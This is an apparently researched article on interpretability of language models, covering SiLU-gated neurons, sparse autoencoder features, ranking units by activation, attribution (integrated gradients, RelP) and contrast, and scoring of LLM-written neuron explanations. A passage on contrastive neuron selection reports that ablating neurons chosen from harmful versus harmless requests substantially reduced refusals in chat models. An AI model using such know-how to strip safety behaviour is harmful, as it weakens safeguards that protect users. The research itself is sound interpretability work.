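# Ranking neurons and features in language models and testing the explanations given for them

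## Neurons, features and the explanations attached to them

Automated interpretability is the use of AI systems to describe the internal parts of other AI systems. A large language model contains hundreds of thousands of small computing units whose behaviour developers don't design but which emerges in training. Researchers who want to know why a model gave an answer, or whether it has habits its developers didn't intend, therefore have to find out what the units respond to. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) trace the automated approach to 2023, when a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. Similar catalogues now exist for newer models. A typical entry holds a unit's number, some passages on which the unit is most active, a phrase describing what it responds to and a score for the phrase.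 Software sorts the entries so that a person or an AI agent investigating the model can start with a few dozen units.

### What a neuron computes

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines this list as a running sum, to which each layer adds an attention output and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) output. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP works on one token at a time, and its hidden units are the neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token.

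Each neuron in a current model has three weight vectors. The first two each combine with the residual stream to give a single number, the gate and the up-projection. The neuron's activation is then

activation = SiLU(gate) × up-projection, where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)).

SiLU leaves a large positive number almost unchanged and reduces a large negative one to nearly zero. In between, its output dips below zero, but never further than about −0.28. The gate therefore lets the up-projection through with its sign unchanged when the gate's input is large and positive, and lets very little through when that input is large and negative. Four made-up cases show the arithmetic.

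| Gate | Up-projection | SiLU(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 |

Older networks had no gate, and many of them set negative values to zero. Feldhus and Kopf define a neuron as having fired if its activation is positive, which fits those networks. In a gated neuron, a strongly negative activation is as much a response as a strongly positive one, and the two can occur on different kinds of text. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. The neuron's most negative activations occur on passages about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, and its most positive ones occur on passages that mention the eastern Sierra or beers from the east coast.

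The third weight vector is the neuron's output. The neuron multiplies this fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. The context determines how much of the vector is added and with which sign, and a negative activation adds the vector's reverse. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron in layer 28 of the same Llama model whose negative activations push the model towards the word "John", both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels.

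Splitting activations by sign can still group different cases together, because an activation is positive both when the gate and up-projection are positive and when both are negative. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, another open model, whose output vector is close to the model's representation of "again". On 67.7% of tokens, the gate was open and the up-projection negative, and the strongest of these cases came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead". The link to "again" appeared when both were negative, on about 17% of tokens, for instance at "once" in "once again". A list of the neuron's largest positive activations would not have revealed this link, because the top of the list is filled with cases where both were positive, in which Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern.

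### Why researchers turned to features

Neurons were the obvious place to start. Early studies found that some matched recognisable concepts, but many did not. In the best-known example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a single neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things, so no short phrase covers them all.

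The leading explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction spread over many neurons. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation from this hypothesis because readers kept treating the two as the same. A neuron might also look polysemantic because the person inspecting it missed what the inputs that activate it have in common.

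If superposition is right, the sensible units to study are the directions, and someone has to find them first. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Arora and colleagues give its first half as

f = g(W(x − b₁) + b₂).

Here x is a list of activations from the model, W is a matrix of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and g is a simple function that traditionally sets negative values to zero. The result f is much longer than x, eight times as long in the SAEs that Arora and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B. The second half of the SAE approximates x by adding up one fixed vector per entry of f, each multiplied by that entry's value. Training favours an accurate approximation with few non-zero entries in f. Each entry of f is a feature, its value on a token is the feature's activation, and its fixed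 vector is the direction the feature represents. With the traditional g, a feature's activation is never negative, so there is no need to consider polarity.

Some of the evidence for the switch came from a direct comparison of features with neurons in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024. The paper reports on an SAE with about a million features for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers inspected random samples of 50 features and 50 neurons by hand, and found that the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret. A further comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons gave the same result. The researchers also correlated a sample of features with every neuron in the earlier layers to check whether the SAE had merely rediscovered existing neurons, which would have made it not worth training.

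Features also have drawbacks. They require training an SAE, which never reconstructs the activations exactly. Arora and colleagues prefer neurons partly because of this error and partly because features tend to split into narrower ones. Their work is one of several that reopened the question in 2026. Shone and Dunlap also argue for neurons, as do Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Cammarata goes further and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition. The debate continues, and in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) re-examined part of the case for neurons on 23 open models. The method for attaching an explanation to a unit is much the same for neurons and features.

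### From a corpus to a written explanation

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce produced explanations for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neuron 8,883 in layer 31 is a useful example because they published several attempts to explain it, including the bad ones.

They combined a million chatbot conversations with a 10-billion-token sample of web text, and took short passages of about 65 tokens each, not counting the standard chat header. They split this corpus into three equal parts so that they could test an explanation on different passages from those used to write it. They then ran the model on the text and recorded the neuron's activation on every token. They ranked passages by their highest activation, and the top passages became the neuron's exemplars. The passages with the most negative activations formed a separate set.

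Four of the positive exemplars for neuron 8,883 have unrelated subjects, but each contains the letters "ab" or their Cyrillic equivalents. A notice to shareholders in capital letters contains the word "ABLE", a software bug report has the status "NOTABUG", an Italian sentence about black holes contains "stabilito", and a Russian sentence about datasets contains "наборов", which begins with the Cyrillic letters for "nab".

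The explainer, a language model, then received 10 to 20 exemplars with the strongly activating tokens marked and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. A single description is often inaccurate, so Choi and colleagues collected several candidates for each neuron, 25 per polarity for the published catalogue. They chose among them with a scorer, a language model that predicts the activation on each token of a passage, given the passage and a candidate explanation. The score measures how closely the predictions follow the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

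For neuron 8,883 the five published candidates scored as follows:

- word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB": 0.86
- tokens with particular capital letters, especially "A" and "B": 0.28
- mentions of stability, reliability or quality: 0.08
- delimited technical or context-specific terms: 0.04
- terms from technical information or official documentation: 0.01

The third candidate shows how an explanation can go wrong. "Stable" contains the right letters, and an explainer that considers what the marked words mean but not how they are spelled could easily produce this explanation. A person skimming the exemplars might do the same. The winning explanation is also imperfect, since its full version includes "aty" and "EB", which fit the pattern poorly.

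An explanation made this way covers only part of what the neuron does. It is based on the passages where the neuron's activation is highest, and Choi and colleagues state that it does not represent the neuron's behaviour at lower levels. It also describes what activates the neuron, which may not resemble what the neuron adds to the residual stream. For example, the Transluce catalogue's entry for the "John" neuron does not mention John.

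### Two things called ranking

Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all, and each has two polarities to explain. Choi and colleagues had a human expert explain one polarity each of 100 neurons, which took six hours. At that pace, explaining both polarities of every neuron would take about 55,000 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work. The automated pipeline did it for about five cents a neuron. Reading all the explanations at ten seconds each would still take more than a year of working days, so every tool puts some units first, and most go unread.

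One way is to rank units by their response to a prompt. The tool lists the units with the strongest activations or the highest attribution, an estimate of how much each unit's activation changed a chosen output. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ranked neurons by attribution for ten million prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, they kept the five neurons per layer with the highest attribution to the model's predicted next token. Such a ranking applies to a particular input or to a set of inputs that share some behaviour.

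The other way to rank neurons is by explanation score. Choi and colleagues used these scores to choose among candidate explanations for a single neuron, but the scores can also rank neurons by how well their explanations predict their activations. This ranking depends on the catalogue and the passages used for scoring, and does not require a prompt from an investigator.

Response rankings and explanation scores are easy to confuse because an interface typically lists the units that responded to a prompt alongside their explanations. If someone shuffled the catalogue so that every neuron carried another neuron's explanation, most of the explanation scores would fall sharply, but the response ranking would stay the same because neither activation nor attribution uses the text. If the investigator instead kept the catalogue as it was and entered a new prompt, the response ranking might change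 completely, but the scores would not. Consistently picking out the same units is therefore not evidence that their labels are right, and high explanation scores don't show which units mattered for a given answer.

In practice, Choi and colleagues sometimes found neurons with high attribution whose activations lay outside the top range from which the exemplars came, so the explanations might not describe the text in question. While using their own interface, they found neurons labelled as biblical that were active on examples with nothing biblical in them. An explanation can therefore be wrong about what a neuron is doing on a given prompt even when the neuron's high place in the response ranking and the explanation's high score are both justified.

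## How tools rank units by activation, attribution and contrast

A tool that ranks units by their response to a prompt has to reduce that response to one number per unit. Different ways of doing this can rank the same units quite differently. As an invented example, three neurons in one model might have these values on one token.

| Neuron | Activation | Extreme quantile | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
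| A | 6.0 | 12 | 0.01 |
| B | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.02 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The extreme quantile is an activation level that the neuron exceeds on only a tiny fraction of tokens in a large corpus. The gradient is the rate at which a chosen model output changes as the neuron's activation rises. Each of the three neurons ranks first under a different commonly used rule.

### Activation and normalised activation

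The rule that needs the least compute sorts neurons by activation alone. It takes one run of the model and gives the order A, B, C. For gated neurons, the tool should sort by absolute value and keep the sign, so it can show the explanation for the right polarity. The pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), which labels the units behind a model's answer, also picks its explanations by sign.

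Ranking by raw activation identifies the neurons that output the largest numbers, which is seldom what an investigator wants to know. Neurons work on different scales. Neuron A's activation of 6.0 is only half its extreme quantile, while neuron B's activation of 1.8 is close to the top of its range. Raw activation also leaves out the length of the neuron's output vector. A neuron with an activation of 2 adds more to the residual stream than one with an activation of 6 if the first neuron's vector is more than three times as long.

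Monitor, an interface that Transluce released in 2024 and that also grouped neurons into clusters, corrected for scale by dividing each activation by the neuron's own extreme quantile:

normalised activation = activation / extreme quantile

B now scores 0.9, A 0.5 and C 0.4, so the order is B, A, C. The rule picks out neurons whose activations are high relative to their own range. It also gives a rough check on the explanations, because the explanations are based on exemplars from the top of each neuron's range. B's explanation is therefore more likely to fit this token than C's.

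The division causes trouble when the quantile is very small. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, an older model from Meta, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Such a neuron has a quantile of zero, so the ratio is undefined. In a gated network, activations are almost never exactly zero, but a neuron that barely responds to anything in the corpus can still get a huge score for a slight response to a prompt. The choice of corpus matters for the same reason. If it contains little Finnish, neurons that respond to Finnish words will have low quantiles and will take up much of the list on every Finnish prompt.

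Normalising does not remove neurons that are always active, either. A neuron that stays around 5 and rarely exceeds 6 would score about 0.8 on every token, ahead of A and C. Such neurons also turn up under other ranking rules. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by attribution and found 12 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that appeared in the list for every dataset, at many token positions. They removed these neurons by hand because they seemed to carry no information about the task. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra automated this step in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026). They ran the model on varied prompts, flagged any neuron that was among the top 0.1% of activations on at least 80% of them, and excluded those neurons from every later list. However, the model may well need an always-active neuron, and these lists will always omit it.

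### Attribution

Whether an activation made any difference to the answer depends on what the later layers did with it. Attribution estimates this:

attribution = e × ∂z/∂e

Here e is the neuron's activation, z is a number taken from the model's output, and ∂z/∂e is the gradient. A common choice for z is a token's logit, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. If z were linear in e, setting e to zero would lower z by exactly e × ∂z/∂e. In the example, C scores 0.30, A 0.06 and B −0.036. C ranks first despite having the weakest activation, because the output is fifty times as sensitive to C as to A. B's negative score means its activation lowered z, so removing B should raise it. Many tools sort by absolute value, which doesn't change the order here, but someone who reads the list as "neurons that supported this answer" would be wrong about B.

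The formula is appealing because it takes much less compute than ablation. Ablating each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B to measure its effect would take 458,752 further runs for a single prompt. One backward pass, which works from the output back to the input, gives the gradients for all the neurons at once.

The investigator has to choose z, and the ranking depends on the choice. Arora and colleagues studied sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next verb should be "have", not "has". They set z to the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has". A neuron that raises both logits equally then scores zero, which is appropriate for studying how the model makes the verb agree with its subject. If z were the logit of "have" alone, the list would also include neurons that promote verbs in general.

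Attribution is also computed for a neuron at a particular token, so a tool that lists each neuron once has to combine its scores across positions. In the same sentence, neuron 12,056 of layer 19 scored 0.151 at "secretaries" and 0.091 at "cars". Neuron 8,045 of layer 21 scored 0.213 at "cars" and did not make the list elsewhere. The layer-19 neuron ranks higher if the tool adds up these scores, but lower if it takes each neuron's highest score. Scores from different layers also overlap, because an early neuron gets credit for what later neurons do with its output, and those later neurons get credit for it as well.

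The main weakness of the formula is that it assumes z changes in a straight line with e. Suppose that z rises with e until both reach 1 and then stays flat. At e = 3 the gradient is zero, so the attribution is too, but setting e to zero would lower z by 1. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports a test in which neurons ranked by activation difference times gradient were used to steer a model from one completion towards another. The method injected the activation differences between two prompts into the model at the last token. It changed the completion in 75% of runs, in some cases with only five neurons from the later layers. The effect grew smoothly until the intervention reached the full difference and then levelled off, whereas a straight-line estimate would have kept rising. On this evidence, the formula is good at picking candidate neurons but less good at estimating how much each one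 matters.

Integrated gradients, an older and more expensive method, deals with flat stretches by averaging the gradient at several points between a baseline and the actual activation:

attribution = (v − v′) × average of ∂z/∂v at n points between v′ and v

In this formula, v is the activation on the prompt and v′ is the baseline. Of ten points between 0 and 3, three (0.3, 0.6 and 0.9) lie on the slope, where the gradient is 1, and seven lie on the flat part. The average gradient is 0.3, and multiplying it by 3 gives 0.9, close to the true effect of 1. Each point needs its own backward pass. Researchers devised the method for a network's inputs and later adapted it to internal units in ways that are not equivalent. Some versions vary only the unit's own activation, while others vary the whole input and record the gradient at the unit for each point.

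The choice of baseline can also reorder the list. With a baseline of zero, the score reflects the neuron's whole activation. The baseline can instead be the neuron's activation on a paired prompt, such as the same sentence with "secretary" in place of "secretaries", so that the score reflects only the change between the prompts. Suppose A, B and C have activations of 5.8, 0.2 and 0.5 on the paired prompt. The changes are then 0.2, 1.6 and 0.1, and multiplying them by the gradients gives scores of 0.002 for A, −0.032 for B and 0.05 for C. C still ranks first, but A's score is close to zero because A was nearly as active on the paired prompt.

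#### RelP

Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which another group developed at the same time and which needs a single backward pass. After running the model normally, RelP computes gradients while holding three quantities at their values from that run: the attention weights, the factor that rescales the residual stream before each layer, and the multiplier 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) inside SiLU. With these fixed, every operation in the network is linear except the product of gate and up-projection in each neuron.

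Input times gradient counts that product twice. If the gate is 2x and the up-projection is 3x, the neuron's activation is 6x². At x = 1 the activation is 6, but the gradient is 12, so input times gradient gives 12, twice the activation. Each gated neuron on a path would double the attribution again. RelP therefore halves the gradient whenever it passes through such a product, and Arora and colleagues prove that with this half rule the method conserves the total attribution from layer to layer.

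Because RelP freezes the attention weights, its score for a neuron leaves out any effect the neuron has by redirecting attention to a different word. The scores are also estimates from a simplified copy of the network, so Arora and colleagues tested the resulting lists by ablation on the original model.

Another test is whether a list includes neurons whose role researchers already know. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method that learns attribution scores by training, and compares its lists with a set of neurons in one layer that other researchers had shown to be causally involved in several tasks. The results depended on a small constant in the training procedure that few people would expect to affect the ranking, since it exists to prevent division by zero. With the constant at 0.01, the known neurons came very near the top, and the lists matched or beat those from integrated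 gradients. With the constant at its usual default of 10⁻⁸, the lists did no better than chance.

### Neurons compared with features

Arora and colleagues used these methods to ask whether features really give shorter lists than neurons. They took the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and four sentence patterns in which the verb has to agree with its subject. For each pattern they ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the top k, which they call a circuit. On 40 further pairs they then set all other units of the same kind to their average activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb form survived:

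faithfulness = (z with the circuit − z with nothing) / (z with the full model − z with nothing)

"Nothing" means every unit is at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full preference. In a reverse test, only the circuit was ablated. If the circuit contains everything relevant, this should make the preference disappear.

Circuit size depended heavily on what a study counted as a neuron. Earlier comparisons had often used the entries of the MLP's output, each of which mixes the contributions of thousands of neurons. Circuits made of individual neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of these entries. With integrated gradients, feature circuits still needed somewhat fewer units than neuron circuits. With RelP that gap closed, so part of the apparent advantage of features had come from the attribution method. About 200 neurons ranked with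 RelP gave nearly perfect results in both tests.

The result held when the researchers ranked units without paired sentences. In two Gemma 2 models, circuits of neurons were again far smaller than circuits of MLP outputs and nearly as small as circuits of features. RelP also tied for the best average score on a public benchmark for locating the parts of a model behind a behaviour, although that benchmark uses whole attention heads and MLP layers. The sentences in the circuit tests are a favourable case because they follow templates and a single grammatical property decides between two possible answers.

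When the researchers asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. They picked out by hand 23 neurons whose explanations were particularly meaningful and grouped them under headings such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activation of one "say a capital" neuron changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of 50 such questions, so the attributions had identified at least one neuron that mattered. But because the researchers chose the 23 by their explanations, a neuron with a bad explanation was unlikely to be chosen, however high its attribution.

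### Contrast between prompts or models

An investigator often has a behaviour in mind but no single output token that stands for it. Refusing a request, for example, can take many different wordings. A contrast ranking needs only examples with and without the behaviour. Herring and colleagues ran a model on two sets of prompts and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token:

difference = average activation on set 1 − average activation on set 2

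They kept the 0.1% of neurons with the largest absolute differences, which would be about 459 in Llama-3.1-8B. The method, contrastive neuron attribution, uses no gradients, so despite its name it does not estimate a neuron's effect on the output. If the two sets of values given earlier for A, B and C were averages over two sets of prompts, the differences would be 0.2, 1.6 and 0.1, and the ranking would be B, A, C.

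Such a list shows which neurons behave differently on the two sets, whatever the reason. If one set has longer prompts or more medical vocabulary, neurons that respond to length or to medicine will rank high. Herring and colleagues used only eight prompts per set for some tasks, few enough that some of the hundreds of thousands of neurons will differ strongly by chance. For their main benchmark they used 100 per set to make the selection more stable. The rule also has the same scale problem as raw activation, because a neuron with large activations can show a large difference that is small relative to its usual activations.

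The researchers used sets of harmful and harmless requests to select neurons, then ablated those neurons. In chat models this substantially reduced refusals, which is good evidence that many of the neurons contributed to them. They repeated the procedure on the base versions of the same models, before the training that turns them into assistants. The base models also had late-layer neurons with comparable differences between the two sets, but changing those neurons altered only the content of the text. The rankings looked equally convincing for both kinds of model, so the difference was visible only after intervening on the neurons. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience*, a summary of the same work, adds that amplifying the selected neurons still degrades the output, for reasons it leaves open, and that the method is untested on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token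 to a few of many small MLPs.

#### Comparing two versions of a model

The other kind of contrast keeps the text fixed and changes the model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared three chat models before and after training on examples of harmless and harmful answers. The version without this training wrote a response to each prompt, both versions then processed the same text, and the researchers computed a change score for each neuron:

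change score = √(average over the response tokens of (a₁ − a₂)²)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the neuron's activations in the two versions. Because the differences are squared, a neuron that differs by 1 on every token has the same change score, 1, as a neuron that differs by 10 on one token in a hundred. A neuron whose activation rises by 1 on half the tokens and falls by 1 on the other half also scores 1, but the rule of Herring and colleagues would miss it because its average difference is zero.

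To test whether the top neurons mattered, Chen and colleagues had the less safe version write responses while they replaced those neurons' activations at every step with the safer version's. Replacing the activations of about 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total depending on the model, recovered more than 90% of the improvement in safety. Doing the same with an equal number of random neurons, spread over the layers in the same proportions, had no effect. Repeating the training with five random seeds gave sets of top neurons that overlapped by more than 95%.

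This is a more demanding test than most rankings get. It supports the claim that the training worked through these neurons, but it doesn't show what the neurons do. Chen and colleagues found that the top neurons promote food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, and nothing related to safety. Training the models to be helpful instead of safe produced a largely overlapping list, with around 15,000 neurons in common. Copying the activations of the shared neurons from a helpful model into a safe one made the safe model more helpful and less safe, and copying them in the other direction had the opposite effect. The name "safety neurons" therefore describes the comparison that selected them, and a different comparison would have given many of the same neurons a different name.

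The comparison also assumes that a neuron is still the same neuron after training. Chen and colleagues ensured this with a method that only rescales activations, without changing the underlying weights. Developers usually update all the weights, and Chen and colleagues do not know how that would affect the result. Shone and Dunlap have since compared fine-tuned models with their base versions, neuron by neuron, to find behaviours that researchers had planted.

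#### Contrast in attribution

Tools can also combine attribution and contrast by comparing attributions, instead of activations, between two groups of inputs. Arora and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 10,000 addition problems. For each possible last digit, they looked for neurons whose attribution was higher on problems whose answer ended in that digit than on the others. A neuron's score is the probability that its attribution is higher on a random problem from the first group than on a random problem from the second, so 0.5 means that the neuron does not distinguish between the groups.

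For sums ending in 1, the negative activations of neuron 10,677 in layer 21 scored 0.999. The neuron's published explanation is about the conjunction "and". The explanations for neurons found this way generally mentioned numbers or dates at best, not last digits. An investigator who searched the catalogue for arithmetic would have missed this neuron, but the researchers found it easily by ranking because they knew what to compare.

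### Encoded and used information

Contrast rankings have a longer history in language research, where probes used to be the standard tool. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, and researchers can then rank the units by how much they help it predict the property.

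Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three such rankings on multilingual BERT, a model from 2018. They use "neurons" to mean the 768 entries of the list that the model holds for each word after a layer, not the hidden units of an MLP. Their numbers therefore do not transfer directly to the neurons discussed here, although the logic does.

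- The linear ranking trains a classifier that gives each entry a weight, and sorts the entries by the size of their weights.
- The Gaussian ranking assumes that the values of each entry follow a bell curve. It starts with the most informative entry and keeps adding whichever one improves the classifier most.
- Probeless, which Antverg and Belinkov introduced, has no classifier. It averages each entry over the words with each label and adds up the absolute differences between the averages.

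With two labels Probeless is simply a difference in means, the rule that Herring and colleagues later applied to MLP neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov argued that the usual test of a ranking confuses the ranking's quality with the classifier's. The test gives a classifier only the top entries of its own ranking and uses the classifier's accuracy to score the ranking. They instead paired every ranking, including random and reversed ones, with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In about half of these, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. Part of the Gaussian classifier's accuracy came from memorising which words had which labels. With small sets of entries, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

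Their other objection, that a model can encode information it does not use, matters more for audits. To test for use, they modified the top entries of each ranking and measured whether the model's predictions changed with respect to the property in question. The model relied most on the entries Probeless selected, even though Probeless had not excelled at helping the classifiers. The information the model encoded overlapped only partly with the information it used.

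Whether an overlap between two lists is surprising depends on their length and the number of units ranked. Two random lists of k units out of N share k²/N on average, so lists of 100 out of 768 would share about 13. The Probeless lists for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70. For two lists of 50 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B, the expected overlap is about 0.005, so even one shared neuron would be surprising.

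The same gap between encoding and use appears in current systems. In the base models that Herring and colleagues studied, neurons distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but did not control refusals. Shaik and colleagues, in *Redefining Experts*, criticise earlier work on toxic text for treating the units that detect toxicity as the ones that produce it. Attribution comes closer to measuring use because it includes the path from the unit to the output, though only as an estimate. Activation, contrast and probe rankings leave that path out, so a claim about use based on any of them needs an intervention to support it.

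### Whether strong activation marks importance

Lists based on activation would be nearly worthless if the neuron with the weakest activation typically mattered most, as it did in the invented example. Tigges and colleagues, at the company Goodfire, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For every token and in every layer, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons of the experts the router had chosen, and set the remaining 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. They conclude that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are extreme, roughly in the top or bottom 3% of their range.

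So weak activations matter little as a group, and activation is a reasonable first filter. But there could still be neurons like C. The loss is averaged over a lot of text, so a few weak activations could decide particular answers without changing it much.

To test how far the result generalizes, the researcher or group writing as inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every neuron in a layer processes every token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed still rose because the total grew 36-fold.

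| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even the smallest share in Gemma 3 is well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the difference is that their figure excludes their model's shared expert, which processes every token and which they left untouched. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking all of these together would lower the required share to 12%.

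The architecture may explain some of the rest. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) found that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and that the gap widens as the router sends each token to a smaller fraction of the experts. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of this selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. When they sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the input token.

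A list of the top fifty neurons is a convenient length for a person or an AI agent to read, but in the largest Gemma 3 model it covers only about 1/5,700 of the neurons needed to keep the predictions for a single token nearly intact. A list of the same length covers a smaller fraction in a larger model. Such a list can't summarize what the model computed, and a neuron's absence from it is very weak evidence that the neuron played no part.

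The 200 neurons that sufficed for verb agreement do not contradict this, because that test was much easier to pass. The circuits only had to preserve the choice between two forms of a verb, and the experiment held the remaining neurons at their average activations instead of setting them to zero. Those averages could still contain everything the model needs to produce an English verb at all. A short list of neurons can therefore be enough for a narrow question, such as why the model chose one word over another on a certain kind of prompt. Questions about knowledge tend to need longer lists. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

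An investigator can measure whether the top fifty neurons are enough for a given question by keeping those fifty, setting the other neurons to their averages and computing the faithfulness. If most of the behaviour disappears, the explanations of those fifty neurons cannot account for it, even if they are all accurate.

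## How explanations are written and scored

A list of fifty neurons is only as useful as the explanations beside them. Most explanations come from the same loop as the one for neuron 8,883: collect exemplars, propose candidate explanations, score them on new passages and keep the best. Research groups carry out these steps differently, and the same explanation can score 0.6 with one group's method and 0.4 with another's.

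### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the method that later work followed. They showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, with an activation from 0 to 10 listed beside each token, and GPT-4 wrote a description of the neuron. GPT-4 then acted as the simulator, predicting the neuron's activation on every token of a passage given only the description and the passage. Each prediction was the average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gave each number as the next token. For example, if it put half its probability on 8 and half on 10, the prediction was 9. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

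The scores were low, averaging 0.151 according to Choi and colleagues. Feldhus and Kopf note that only about 1,000 neurons, or one in 300, reached 0.8. According to OpenAI's summary, reposted by AI Singapore (2024), GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. Scores were also higher for more capable explainers and for models that the researchers had trained with a different activation function.

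A score may be low because the neuron has no pattern that fits in a phrase, because the explainer missed the pattern, or because the simulator applied a good explanation badly. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Leike, Wu and colleagues warned that even a high-scoring explanation could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes a correlation and not the mechanism behind it. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the most confident of these explanations and found high error rates and little or no causal effect.

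### Transluce's pipeline

Choi and colleagues kept the loop but changed most of its parts. A list of tokens and numbers breaks up the text, so they gave the explainer ordinary running text with the strongly activating tokens marked. They also varied the prompt so that the candidate explanations for each polarity would differ.

Choi and colleagues got higher scores with the marked text than with the list of numbers. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, found that numbers did slightly better on Gemma-2-2B and its SAE features. The two groups also disagree on how many worked examples of good explanations to put in the prompt. Choi and colleagues did best with one, while Puri and colleagues found that quality rose steadily from no examples to twenty. Selection may explain part of the disagreement. A pipeline that keeps the best of many candidates benefits from variety, and Choi and colleagues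 suspect that extra examples make the candidates more alike. But extra examples also lowered their scores when they drew a single candidate, which they note a loss of variety can't explain. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered their scores too.

#### A smaller simulator

The pipeline had to score about 23 million explanations, with 25 candidates for each polarity of every neuron. A large model following a long prompt would have been too slow, so Choi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to read a description and a passage and output a number from 0 to 10 at every token.

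Training such a simulator requires accurate descriptions, which did not yet exist. The researchers therefore trained a first simulator on descriptions picked at random from the candidates. They used it to choose the best candidates for another 2,000 neurons, then trained the final simulator on the chosen descriptions.

The simulator scored each candidate on 25 passages from the second third of the corpus: the 20 that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. The random passages were included to penalise broad descriptions. A description that fits almost any text leads the simulator to predict high activations on the random passages, where the real activations are usually low.

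#### Distillation

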